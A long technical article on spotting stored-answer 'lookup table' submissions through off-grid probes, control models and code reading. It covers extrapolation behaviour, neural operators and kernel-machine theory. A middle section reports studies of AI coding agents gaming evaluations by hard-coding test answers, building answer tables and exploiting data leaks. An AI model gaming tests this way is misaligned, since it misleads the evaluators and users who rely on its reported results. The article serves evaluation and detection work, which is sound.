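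Training on a space-filling set of 3,000 devices instead of a grid raised XGBoost's off-grid R² from 0.579 to 0.995, with a 95% interval of 0.993 to 0.997. To check that the number of devices wasn't responsible, Sarker and Imtiaz trained on three random draws of 2,500 devices from each set. The grid-trained models scored 0.582 ± 0.002 and the models trained on the space-filling set scored 0.9940 ± 0.0002, so the layout of the training data caused the difference.

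A developer who follows ordinary practice would not notice the problem. Five-fold cross-validation trains a model on four fifths of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats until every fifth has been the test set. On the full grid, this ranked XGBoost first, the random forest second and the neural network third, but the order was reversed between grid points. In simulations of four other light-absorbing materials, the model with the best grid score was always the worst between grid points. These results come from one simulator and one type of cell, but the explanation should apply to tree models on any coarse grid where the answer changes a lot between levels.

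### New combinations and noisy inputs

The same paper describes a classifier that diagnoses which of six faults a simulated cell has. The training set included all 15 pairs of faults. For each pair, Sarker and Imtiaz removed all training cells with that pair, retrained the classifier and tested it on cells with the missing pair. The share of completely correct diagnoses fell from 54.1% to 1.6%. The classifier usually named the fault with the stronger electrical signature and missed the other one.

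An evaluator who tested unseen combinations would find a gap of more than 50 points here, even though the predictor stored no answers. The wrong diagnoses were usually half right, which is useful to record, but a table that returned the answer for a similar cell could also be half right.

Measurement noise also had a large effect. When both training and test measurements were noise-free, the classifier's F₁ score, averaged over the diagnoses, was 0.938 (1 is perfect). With realistic noise in the test measurements alone, it scored 0.609, while a version trained with noise scored about 0.84. If the probes are noisier than the evaluation inputs, the score gap includes the effect of that noise.

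### How trees and neural networks continue beyond their data

A tree's output stays flat beyond the training range. In simulations for *Progression* (2024), a study of extrapolation methods, an ordinary random forest performed worst under every shift tested. A version that extends the local trend in a straight line did much better.

The errors can be very large. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that XGBoost was the strongest model for some targets but had R² values of −12.46 and −113.44 on two others. An R² of −113.44 means the squared errors were about 114 times those of always predicting the average. The test data included the network's most stressful day on record, when one input reached 15.3, compared with a maximum of 7.5 in the training data.

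Tree-based models don't always extrapolate poorly. When Sarker and Imtiaz trained models only on light-absorbing layers thinner than 0.6 micrometres and tested them on thicker ones, XGBoost still scored 0.982, and the neural network scored 0.950. A tree-based model's predictions stay constant beyond the training range, which causes little error if the true value hardly changes there.

Outside their training data, ReLU networks tend to continue in straight lines. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved this for an idealised two-layer network with infinitely many units, whose predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with real networks, this happened almost immediately outside the training data, where straight lines fitted the predictions with an R² above 0.99. The networks extrapolated linear functions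 well if the training data covered every direction from the origin. When some variables took only positive values in training, the networks got even linear functions wrong.

For the sine function in the running example, the slope at x = 1 is 2π. A ReLU network that fits the curve well up to that point and then continues at the same slope returns about 1.26 at x = 1.2, where the reference answer is 0.95, and 3.14 at x = 1.5, where it is 0. A tree and the nearest-neighbour table both return roughly 0 at both points, which happens to be right at x = 1.5.

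Networks with other kinds of unit behave differently outside the training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. With sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, the outputs levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in language models, are almost flat on one side only. The trained GELU network contained units facing both ways, so its outputs kept growing in both directions. At x = 200 and x = −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct answer is 40,000.

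Networks with many inputs can behave more like a table with a default answer. Rocha and colleagues discuss a finding by Kang and colleagues that the outputs of such networks tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best single answer for the whole training set. An evaluator who sees nearly the same output for many distant probes may therefore be testing an honest model.

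Rocha and colleagues also measured errors inside the training range. They compared each trained ReLU network with a table of correct values of x², linearly interpolated over equal intervals, with as many straight segments as the network had. In 23 of 24 runs, the network's worst error was larger than the table's. An honest network can therefore do worse between the evaluation inputs than a table with a simple fallback rule.

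Whether an honest model appears to fail can depend on how the evaluator scores its outputs. *TabularMath* (2026) turns school and competition mathematics problems into 114 deterministic calculations and generates rows of inputs and answers from them. TabPFN v2.5, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, had a median R² of 0.999 inside the training range with only 128 rows. Outside that range, where nearly every answer was larger than any in the training data, its median R² was 0.76, and no other tabular method had a median above zero. The study concludes that models of this kind fit the trend but miss the underlying calculation. Even inside the training range, where TabPFN's R² is high, a model that only follows the trend will score badly if the evaluator counts only exact answers as correct.

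### Neural operators on finer grids

Some models have a grid in their outputs. A neural operator takes a function, such as the initial state of a fluid, and predicts another function, such as the fluid's state a second later. Developers usually train it on output values at the points of a coarse grid, but it can also predict values on a finer one. Many papers report that these predictions are accurate without further training, an ability called zero-shot super-resolution. An evaluator can use the new points on the finer grid as off-grid probes.

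Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, prove that no training method can guarantee accuracy on a finer grid than the one used in training. In their example, the correct output at each grid point is a number computed from the input function, multiplied by a fixed but arbitrary sign (1 or −1). A single training example is enough to determine every sign on the coarse grid, so a model can be perfect there and still have no information about the signs at the new points. If the finer grid has m times as many points, the mean squared error is at least (a²/4)(1 − 1/m), where a is the smallest size that the input function can take, however many examples the developer collects.

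They also trained a Fourier neural operator, a widely used type, on a version of this problem with 128 grid points. Its relative error was 0.0066 on that grid, 0.96 on a grid of 256 points and 1.23 on a grid of 512. A program that returned 0 everywhere would have a relative error of 1. An exact-match rule that gave the exact answers at the 128 original points and 0 at the new ones would have relative errors of 0.71 and 0.87 on the two finer grids, so on this problem it would beat the honest model between the original grid points.

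Subedi and Tewari chose this example to be impossible. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid with shock waves, the same type of network had a relative error of 0.058 on its training grid and 0.16 and 0.20 on two finer grids. The errors grew mainly near the shocks, where the solution changes abruptly.

They also prove an error bound for smoother problems. If neither the correct outputs nor the model's outputs can change too quickly from place to place, and both grids are regular, the mean squared error on the finer grid is at most twice the error on the training grid plus an extra term. This term shrinks as the training grid gets finer and stays bounded however fine the test grid is. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) notes that, for sufficiently regular problems, the errors from using a different grid disappear as the resolution increases. It advises developers who need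 new resolutions to plan for them during training.

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, tested models on three standard problems at several resolutions. The models' losses varied little across resolutions for flow through a porous material, by a factor of two for Burgers' equation, and by a factor of ten for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Adding the physical equations to the training objective didn't solve the problem. Training on several resolutions at once improved the results substantially, even when most of the training data was coarse data, which takes little compute to generate.

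The gap for honest neural operators ranges from almost nothing to as large as a table's, depending on the problem and the training data. An evaluator therefore can't set a single threshold in advance for what counts as a suspicious gap.

### Training a control model

To measure the gap an honest model would have, the evaluator trains a control model on the author's training data, without the evaluation answers, and runs it on the same evaluation inputs and probes. If the control has a similar gap, the submission's gap is no longer evidence of a lookup table.

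*ConStat* (2024) applies a similar idea to contaminated language models. It compares a suspected model's scores on a benchmark and a reference benchmark with other models' scores on both. For the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the reference benchmarks are rephrased questions, newly generated questions and a separate benchmark, MathQA. If the reference questions are harder, the other models should do worse on them too.

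The control should be the same type of model as the author claims to have submitted. In the solar-cell study, the R² of a neural network trained on the grid was only 0.004 lower between grid points. An honest XGBoost submission would look dishonest compared with that network, while a nearest-neighbour table might escape suspicion if the control were XGBoost. A dishonest author has a reason to claim a type of model that is known to fail between grid points, so the evaluator should also ask for the training code and settings and run them. Getting a model whose individual outputs match the submission's supports the claim much better than finding a similar score gap.

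The control must also predict well enough for its gap to be informative. A program that always returns the same answer can have a gap of 0, because it is equally bad on both sets. The evaluator should tune the control until its score on held-out training data is competitive, then train it several times with different random seeds. The spread in gaps between runs shows how much of a difference in gaps is due to chance.

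### A control that clears the suspect, and one that doesn't

The submission with 198 of 200 evaluation inputs and 120 of 200 probes correct has a gap of 99% − 60% = 39 points. Its author says it is a tree model trained on a coarse grid. The evaluator trains a tree model on the same data, and it gets 196 evaluation inputs and 126 probes right. Its gap is 98% − 63% = 35 points, so the submission's gap is only 4 points larger.

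If the evaluator treats the two results as independent, the standard error of this difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 5 points. The 95% interval for the excess gap is then −6 to 14 points. Since both programs answered the same questions, a paired comparison is usually more precise. It uses only the inputs on which one program is right and the other wrong. With 30 such probes and 4 such evaluation inputs, the interval narrows to about −2 to 10 points.

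The honest control model, given the same data, has much the same weakness, so the score gap doesn't show that the submitted program is a lookup table. The program could still be one, because a table with a nearest-neighbour fallback on the same grid might also get about 60% of the probes right. The evaluator would need other evidence, such as where the output jumps.

Now suppose the control gets 184 evaluation inputs (92%) and 178 probes (89%) right. Its gap is 3 points, and the submission's gap is 36 points larger (95% interval about 27 to 45). The training data is therefore enough to train a model that works between the evaluation inputs, so hard probes or a coarse grid can't explain the submission's result.

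The submission's 7-point lead on the evaluation inputs does not show that it is a better model, because a better model should do at least as well on the probes, and this one scored 29 points lower. A badly overfitted model could show this pattern if its training data included the evaluation answers. Unsuitable settings might also produce a large gap, but they would not easily explain the 99% score. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by running the author's training code. If five runs give gaps of 2 to 5 points, the submitted program was almost certainly not produced by that code, and the evaluator has good grounds to inspect the file.

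### Result patterns and likely explanations

| Evaluation inputs | Probes | Control model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High on both | A working predictor, or a table whose rows and fallback rule are good enough for these probes |
| High | Low | The same gap | A limit of the training data or model type; the gap says little about a table |
| High | Low | High on both | Stored answers, or a model trained on the evaluation answers |
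| High | Error messages or one repeated answer | High on both | An exact-match table, or a difference in input format |
| High | Slightly lower | No gap | Stored answers for some inputs, or chance; more probes are needed |
| High | High inside the range, low beyond it | The same | Ordinary failure to extrapolate |
| High | Low | Several model types fail on the same probes | Wrong reference answers, a tolerance that is too tight, or behaviour that the training data doesn't reveal |

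## What fresh inputs have caught in tests of AI agents

Two recent studies gave AI agents programming tasks, then ran the programs on tests the agents had not seen. A third did the same with trained predictors. All three found reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Some of the hacks used stored answers, but fresh inputs exposed these less clearly than the argument from unseen inputs might suggest.

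### Programs that special-case their tests

Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents had ten minutes per problem. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran the finished program on them. They treated a program as suspicious if it passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

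Of the 462 submissions, 13 contained hard-coded answers. The hidden tests flagged seven of these. Three more failed some of the visible tests too, mostly because Claude had stored only a few of the answers, so they had no perfect visible score for the hidden tests to contradict. The remaining three passed all the visible and hidden tests.

Nine of the 13 came from nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests. In one of these problems, any pair of numbers that meets a condition is a correct answer, but the test for the input 1 accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass that test without copying the answer. Gabor and colleagues note that agents often combined hard-coded cases with a general algorithm, and such a program can pass hidden tests because the general algorithm works.

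The hidden tests also flagged four programs that were not hard-coded. Three used a correct algorithm that was too slow for the largest inputs, and one missed an unusual case. Each failed only one hidden test, so requiring two failures to flag a program would have cleared all four, though it might also have cleared some of the hard-coded programs.

Claude Code also submitted 30 heuristic solutions to the 145 problems with sound tests. Visible tests caught 24 of them, and hidden tests caught three of the other six. The last three passed because the tests for the problem covered its possible inputs poorly. The hidden tests were a random share of the same collection, so they had the same weakness. An evaluator can avoid this weakness by generating new inputs, but not by only setting aside some of the existing tests.

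Zhao and colleagues, who found the 2,900-line table of compiler outputs, studied much larger programs. They made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent that works with many models) on 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Tasks had an average of 59 tests that the agents could see, each covering a single feature, and 93 hidden tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test would use all three in one query.

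Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. The table's gap of 97 points was extreme, but the median gap on the compiler task was still 55 points for agents using the search procedure that had selected the table. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database that stored no answers passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

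Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking. That is too broad for an evaluator looking for stored answers, because their hidden tests were harder than the visible ones, which could produce a gap without any stored answers. They also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and nobody had tuned to their tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, but it often accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two.

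The clearest sign of the table was its 0% score on the hidden tests. A program that implements even part of the C language should compile some new programs correctly, as the discarded genuine compiler did. An evaluator could make the comparison clearer by adding hidden tests that each cover a single feature and are as easy as the visible ones. The database with poorly connected features should pass most of these tests, while a table would still fail them.

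Showing agents more tests did not reliably replace hidden ones. When agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues used ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing, and hid most of the test cases. In 46.8% of the evaluations, the program had improved on the visible cases but not on the full hidden set. Ordinary overfitting can cause this without a table.

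Newer agents also write code just to pass a particular test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to cheat on it. Of the agents running gpt-5.6-luna alone, 7% broke the rule. Among agents in teams who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% broke it in the first round. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time.

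### Trained predictors that look up answers

*BAITBENCH* tested seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 180 runs each. The agents had to build a program that predicts a number or a yes/no label from 50 numerical variables. They could check the program's score on a visible test set as often as they liked. The researchers scored the final program on new rows where a planted shortcut no longer worked.

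In one task, each row belongs to an entity, which could represent a user or device. Every entity has four rows in the training data and one in the visible test set. About 40% of the variance in the correct answers comes from the 50 variables, 40% from a fixed offset for each entity, and 20% from noise. The variables contain no information about the offset, but a program can estimate it by averaging the entity's four training answers. The new rows all come from new entities, which have no training answers to average.

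The following table gives each program's root-mean-square error, estimated from these proportions, in standard deviations of the correct answers.

| Program | Visible test rows | More rows from the same entities | Rows from new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of the 50 variables | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Table of entity averages that returns the overall average for a new entity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
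| Linear model plus a table of entity offsets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

An evaluator who collects more rows from the same entities will see no gap for any of the three programs. If the program will have to handle new users or devices, the probes must include some. The linear model with added offsets does have a gap, so its visible score overstates its accuracy. But it is as accurate on new entities as the honest linear model, so a user with new entities would lose nothing by choosing it.

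In another task, each visible test row and four training rows are slightly altered copies of the same original row, and all five have the same correct answer. The copies are typically about 0.15 apart, while unrelated rows are about 10 apart, so a nearest-neighbour rule gets practically every visible row right. The new rows have no copies in the training data, so the rule can only return an unrelated row's answer.

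In the third task, every label is a coin flip, so there is nothing to learn. The smallest version has only 20 rows in its visible test set. An agent that tries 50 unrelated random predictors has about a 65% chance of finding one that gets at least 15 of those rows right. That predictor would score at least 75% on the visible test set but only about 50% on new rows. The agent can therefore produce a 25-point gap just by choosing the predictor with the best visible score, without storing any answers.

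On average, two AI judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copy task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Telling agents not to rely on leaks, duplicates or similar shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only about six percentage points, so an evaluator can't count on a rule against stored answers to prevent them.

In the two tasks with numerical answers, the median increase in error from the visible rows to the new ones was 1.005 for runs that the judges classed as hacking and 0.012 for the others. For the coin flips, the median drop in accuracy was 25 points for the hacking runs and half a point for the others. Around 70% of the runs that the judges cleared also did at least slightly worse on the new rows, so only a large gap is a useful warning. But the judges saw the scores on the new rows before deciding, so these figures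 don't independently confirm that a large gap identifies a hack.

### The pet-adoption entry of 2019

In the pet-adoption competition, a much earlier case, people rather than AI agents submitted a predictor with stored answers. PetFinder.my (2019) announced the winners that April, and Kaggle disqualified the first-place team in January 2020. According to Vice, Kaggle permanently banned the team member it held mainly responsible, who apologised and said he would return the prize money.

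Minixhofer found the stored answers in the code, not through a test on new pets, so the case doesn't show how well such a test would have worked.

The published figures allow a rough calculation, but they don't fit together. Vice reports a winning score of 0.912, stored answers for about one pet in ten, and a score of about 0.43 without them. If the score behaves roughly like an average over the pets, the stored answers would have raised it to

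0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.43 = 0.49.

The team would have needed stored answers for about 85% of the pets to score 0.912. That score seems the more doubtful figure, because PetFinder.my's founder wrote that the team had used only some of the answers to keep its score "realistic".

The entry would have scored about 0.43 on new pets whether its official score was 0.912 or 0.49. If the official score was 0.912, the gap would have been 0.48, and a few dozen new pets would have been enough to reveal it. If it was 0.49, the gap would have been only about 0.06. In that case, if the score is treated as the share of correct predictions, an evaluator would have needed about 1,200 test pets and 1,200 new ones for an 80% chance of getting a 95% interval for the gap that excludes zero.

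A gap of 0.06 could also have an innocent explanation, because pets listed later may be harder to predict. The other leading entries could have served as control models to check this.

A quicker check would have been to make trivial changes to the test pets' data. DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy* reports that the team had encoded the answers in what looked like a random identifier for each pet. An evaluator could have changed the identifier and added a space to the end of the description. A real model's prediction should barely change, but if the lookup relied on either field, it would probably fail and the program would fall back on its model. If the model disagreed with half the stored answers, about one prediction in 20 would change, and a random sample of 90 test pets would have a 99% chance of including at least one such change. This check requires no new answers, so the evaluator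 wouldn't have had to wait for newly listed pets to find homes.

### How far results on code apply to predictors

The studies of code and of trained predictors both show that agents sometimes take answers within reach when only the visible score counts, so an evaluator of either kind of submission has reason to check for this. Gabor and colleagues found hard-coded answers in about 3% of submissions, while *BAITBENCH* classed 57% of runs as hacking. The two studies counted different things, since the *BAITBENCH* figure includes programs that exploited overlaps between the training and test data, which is not the same as storing the evaluation answers. Both studies also deliberately made cheating easy, so neither gives a rate for ordinary submissions.

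The size of the gap doesn't transfer well to other problems either. The compiler table scored 0% on new inputs because the output of one C program is rarely the right output for another. A table for a smooth function of a few variables can do much better by returning or blending the answers for nearby inputs. This was unlikely to help the predictors in *BAITBENCH*, because with 50 independent variables even the closest unrelated row is far away. None of these studies tested a table that falls back on nearby answers for a slowly changing function, where fresh inputs are least likely to expose it.

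A single failure is also more informative for code than for a predictor, because even a good predictor makes some errors. If the specification determines the correct output and the program has enough time to run, one wrong answer proves that the program has a bug.

### Fresh inputs compared with reading the code

Gabor and colleagues also had AI judges read each problem and the final code, but not the tests. On the 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised three false alarms. The hidden tests also raised three false alarms, but flagged only six of the 11 submissions that contained hard-coded answers. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every confirmed hack, so the hidden tests caught no additional ones.

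A reader can spot a hard-coded answer in a short program even if the program fails a visible test or also contains a working algorithm. The hidden tests could flag a program only if it passed every visible test and then failed a hidden one. Six of the 13 hard-coded submissions did not meet that condition, so the results reflect the design of the test as well as the limits of fresh inputs. Comparing accuracy on visible and hidden tests doesn't require a perfect visible score, but ten hidden tests are too few to measure a small gap.

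The comparison may also overstate how accurate the judges were. Human reviewers looked at the submissions that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, but only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that no check flagged would usually have counted as honest. Contest programs are also short. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which AI judges did substantially worse on larger codebases, and few human reviewers could read a 186,000-line compiler closely.

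In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats. Testing on fresh inputs might have missed many of these, because a program that solves the problem properly and contains one special case for the faulty test will get practically every new input right. But this figure doesn't measure how often the reviewer would reject honest code, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have caught all 172 cheats.

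Part of reading a submission can be automated. *TestJack* (2026) describes a check that extracts the numbers and pieces of text in a submission and searches the tests for them. A reviewer then has to consider each match, because a shared 0 or standard error message is usually harmless, while an exact expected output is not. The reviewer also looks for "if" statements that single out the test inputs.

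Encoding can defeat this kind of search. The compiler table identified each test program by its hash, so a search for the programs' text would have found nothing, although a search for their outputs might have succeeded. The pet-adoption team's encoded answers would also have been hard to find this way. Encoding doesn't affect a test on new inputs, because the evaluator only needs the program's outputs.

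Sometimes the final code contains no sign of a hack. In the coin-flip task, the two *BAITBENCH* judges agreed on 41 cases of hacking, and in all 41 the evidence came from the record of the agent's work, not directly from the submitted program. Someone who read only the final file could have mistaken it for an ordinary classifier, but testing it on a large set of new rows would show that it did no better than chance.

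Fresh inputs don't catch every exploit. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some exploits also passed a rerun on held-out data.

Gabor and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as a first filter, so that an AI judge has fewer programs to read. This saves money in a large evaluation, but in their own data the filter would have missed nearly half of the hard-coded submissions. An evaluator who uses it should therefore also have the judge read a random sample of the programs that the tests didn't flag.

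## What a passed probe leaves undecided: interpolants, formulas and hybrids

If a submission passes enough random probes, the evaluator can conclude that its outputs are nearly always within tolerance in the region the probes covered. Passing doesn't show how the program computes those outputs, because very different programs can produce the same ones.

In the running example, with a tolerance of 0.05, the fitted polynomial passes every probe between 0 and 1. So do the 11-row table with linear interpolation and a single line of code that returns sin(2πx). The polynomial's author used training data, the table's author copied the evaluation answers, and the formula's author needed no data. A user who wants sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1 could use any of the three, but the polynomial is the only one that gives a researcher evidence of how well a training method works.

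### Learning methods that keep their training data

Storing examples and reading answers from them is a standard form of machine learning. A nearest-neighbour classifier "trains" by saving its data. Kernel regression also keeps its examples, and predicts with a weighted sum over them. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives the general form of such a model, apart from an optional final transformation, as

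y = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here x is the new input and the xᵢ are the training inputs. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the weights aᵢ and the constant b.

Linear interpolation has this form. Its kernel K(x, xᵢ) is 1 − |x − xᵢ|/h when the two inputs are less than h apart and 0 otherwise, its weights are the stored answers, and b is 0. With h = 0.1, the kernel at x = 0.32 is 0.8 for the row at 0.3, 0.2 for the row at 0.4 and 0 for every other row. These are the shares that linear interpolation gives the two stored answers. Somebody who honestly fitted a kernel machine with this kernel to the 11 points would get the same program as somebody who typed in the table and the interpolation rule.

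An evaluator therefore can't treat stored data as proof of cheating. A nearest-neighbour model has to predict the evaluation answers if it stores only separate training examples, but it can look them up if it stores the answers themselves. The code can be identical in both cases, so the evaluator has to find out where the stored data came from.

### Domingos's claim about gradient descent

Domingos argues that neural networks are also a kind of kernel machine. Developers usually train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of the total error on the training examples. His argument goes as follows:

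1. The gradient of the output at x lists how fast that output changes with each parameter. A small training step changes the output by the dot product of this gradient and the step.
2. The step is a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes the gradient of its own output, multiplied by an error signal that measures how much the loss would fall if that output changed.
3. The step's effect on the output at x is therefore also a sum over the training examples. Each term is an error signal times the dot product of the gradients at x and at xᵢ. This dot product, the tangent kernel, is large when the same parameters strongly affect both outputs in the same way.
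4. Adding up all the steps gives the final output at x, which is the untrained model's output plus one accumulated contribution from each training example.

To get the kernel-machine form, Domingos defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel summed over training. He then multiplies and divides each contribution by the path kernel. The weight aᵢ becomes an average of example i's error signal, and b is the untrained model's output at x.

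The one-parameter model f(x) = wx illustrates this. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so the tangent kernel for two inputs is their product. Suppose training starts at w = 0 and uses one example, with input 1 and answer 2. Training raises w to 2, and the accumulated error signal is also 2. At x = 3 the trained model returns 6, which is the kernel (3 × 1) times the accumulated signal (2). The formula attributes the whole prediction to the training example, although the trained program contains only w = 2.

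The theorem requires a differentiable model and loss, and it is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Domingos considers the limit a good approximation in practice because developers usually have to use small steps. He leaves open how well the result holds otherwise.

### Objections to the kernel-machine reading

Domingos points out that his weights aᵢ and his b depend on x, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) defines a kernel machine as having weights that don't depend on x, so his formula doesn't qualify. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) attributes the dependence on x to the multiply-and-divide step.

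This objection is serious because almost any function f has the kernel-machine form if the weights can depend on x without restriction. Setting a₁ to f(x)/K(x, x₁), and the other weights and b to 0, gives f(x) wherever K(x, x₁) isn't zero. The theorem is informative because of the specific sum over training examples in step 4. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, recommend stopping at that sum because weights that depend on x are hard to interpret. They note that the rate at which the output changes during training is exactly a kernel machine.

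Bell and colleagues also find that training with the step sizes used in practice departs from the smooth path enough to cause significant errors. They derive an exact formula for finite steps, but it generally gives a separate kernel machine for each step. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the steps combine into one kernel machine if the untrained model returns the same output for every input. Their kernel treats training points differently from other inputs, so the formula isn't guaranteed to be continuous.

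Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the sum over examples to Adam and other common training methods with finite steps. Their result describes the network's average output over the random choices made in training, with an error proportional to the step size. It assumes a smooth network, so it doesn't cover networks with ReLU units.

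Even a version without these restrictions would not show that an honest network is a stored table of evaluation answers. The sum runs over the training examples, and it measures similarity by comparing gradients, whereas a nearest-neighbour fallback uses the distance between inputs. Domingos gives the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be far apart as inputs but have similar gradients.

The theorem also doesn't determine how well a trained network will do on unfamiliar inputs. Courtois and colleagues trained networks on strings of 128 zeros and ones, where the correct output at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. They trained on 10,000 of the more than 10¹⁴ possible strings with ten ones. One small network learned the rule, with an error of about 10⁻⁷ on strings with twenty ones. A larger network had an error of about 10⁻³ on strings with ten ones and 10⁻² on strings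 with twenty. Both networks might pass probes with ten ones at a loose tolerance, although only the small one had learned the rule.

### A simulator that beat the learned models

A program that contains the right formula passes every probe without being trained. In *How an AI Agent Cracked an Industry Benchmark* (2026), PhysicsX, a company that builds learned surrogates for engineering simulations, gives its own account of a much harder case than sin(2πx).

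The benchmark, Tensile2D, belongs to a collection from the aerospace company Safran. A program has to predict how a notched square of material stretches under load, including the stresses throughout it. Participants get 500 simulations with answers for training and 200 without answers. Safran withholds the equation that relates stress to strain so that participants can't rebuild the simulator.

A PhysicsX researcher asked an AI agent to try anyway. The agent wrote a simulator in Python, compared its results with the 500 known answers, and revised the equations with help from other models. PhysicsX reports that even the first version beat the best learned surrogate. When one fitted constant came out as 1.0535, the agent reasoned that a human designer was unlikely to have chosen that number, so the equation was probably wrong. It replaced another constant, 1.42, with √2. The final version had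 errors of about 10⁻⁸ on validation examples and took a median of 0.437 seconds per simulation. Its error on the public leaderboard was zero to the precision shown.

Before submitting the simulator, PhysicsX scored one of its older models against the simulator's outputs and got a total error 2.1% different from the public one. The agent suspected that the leaderboard scored only some of the 200 test cases. It tried 85 possible selections and found that the even-numbered cases reproduced the public score. The simulator was already finished by the time the agent learned which cases counted.

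New probes would probably confirm that this simulator is excellent. An engineer with the same kind of part would find it useful, perhaps more so than a learned surrogate. But the benchmark was meant to find which learned models work best, and the simulator's score doesn't help with that. The simulator is also only partly handwritten, because the agent fitted constants to the training data.

### A network with a table of corrections

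Other programs openly combine a learned model with a stored table. *Reliable Hybrid Neural Surrogates for Multidimensional Grids* (Kord Valeshabadi and Rezaie, 2026) describes one for double parton distributions, which physicists use to calculate collisions where two pairs of particles inside the protons interact at once. There is one distribution for each of 121 pairs of particle types, and each depends on four variables. The full table contains about 554 million active values and takes up 2.6 gigabytes as text or 707 mebibytes compressed.

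Kord Valeshabadi and Rezaie trained a small network on a sample of the table's grid points to predict a correction to a simple estimate based on single-particle distributions. They then compared its output with every active value in the table and stored the original value wherever the network missed by more than 2%, or by more than a small absolute tolerance for values near zero. They had to store 3,845,458 values, or 0.694%.

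| | Full table | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Size on disk | 707.12 MiB | 66.65 MiB |
| Peak memory | 4.27 GiB | 138.20 MiB |
| Start-up time | 2.53 s | 0.238 s |
| Points evaluated per second | about 31,000 | about 26,000 |

The network supplies more than 99% of the hybrid's values, but its 166,009 parameters, at four bytes each, take up only about 1% of the hybrid's disk space. It is also accurate at grid points it didn't train on. Even with mirror-image copies, the training sample covered at most about two fifths of the grid points. If every miss had been at one of the other points, the network would still have been right for about 99% of the values there.

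For an input between grid points, the program gets the values at up to 16 surrounding points from the network or the stored corrections, then interpolates between them as the full table would. Because it never runs the network at the requested input, off-grid probes would not measure the network directly. The interpolated outputs may show kinks at the grid points, like those of a plain table with linear interpolation, even though a network computed nearly all the values.

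The pet-adoption entry also combined a real model with stored answers, but its authors hid the answers. The physicists tell users about the stored values and use them to reproduce an existing table.

### Three ways to draw the line

An evaluator can judge these programs by how their authors obtained the answers, whether the authors used evaluation answers, or whether each program does what its author claimed. For the interpolated table and the sine formula, the table covers the case where the author called the program a learned predictor.

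| Program | Learned from examples? | Used evaluation answers? | Fits its author's claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour model of separate training data | Yes | No | Yes, if the author described it |
| 11 evaluation answers with linear interpolation | Arguably | Yes | Misleading at best |
| Handwritten sin(2πx) | No | No | No |
| PhysicsX's simulator | Partly | No, by the company's account | Yes, as a simulator |
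| Double-parton hybrid | Mostly | Yes, if the grid is the evaluation set | Yes |
| Pet-adoption entry | Partly | Yes | No |

**How the authors obtained the answers** matters most when the purpose is to compare learning methods. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a leaderboard for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. It ranks trained and hand-coded weights separately. The smallest hand-coded entry has 10 parameters and the smallest trained one has 62, and both got every sum right on the same 10,000 random test pairs. The test therefore can't distinguish the two kinds, although hand-coded entries help show whether a network of that size can represent addition, while trained entries help show whether a generic training algorithm can find the right weights. Some programs, such as PhysicsX's simulator, are hard to classify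 this way because they are partly fitted and partly designed.

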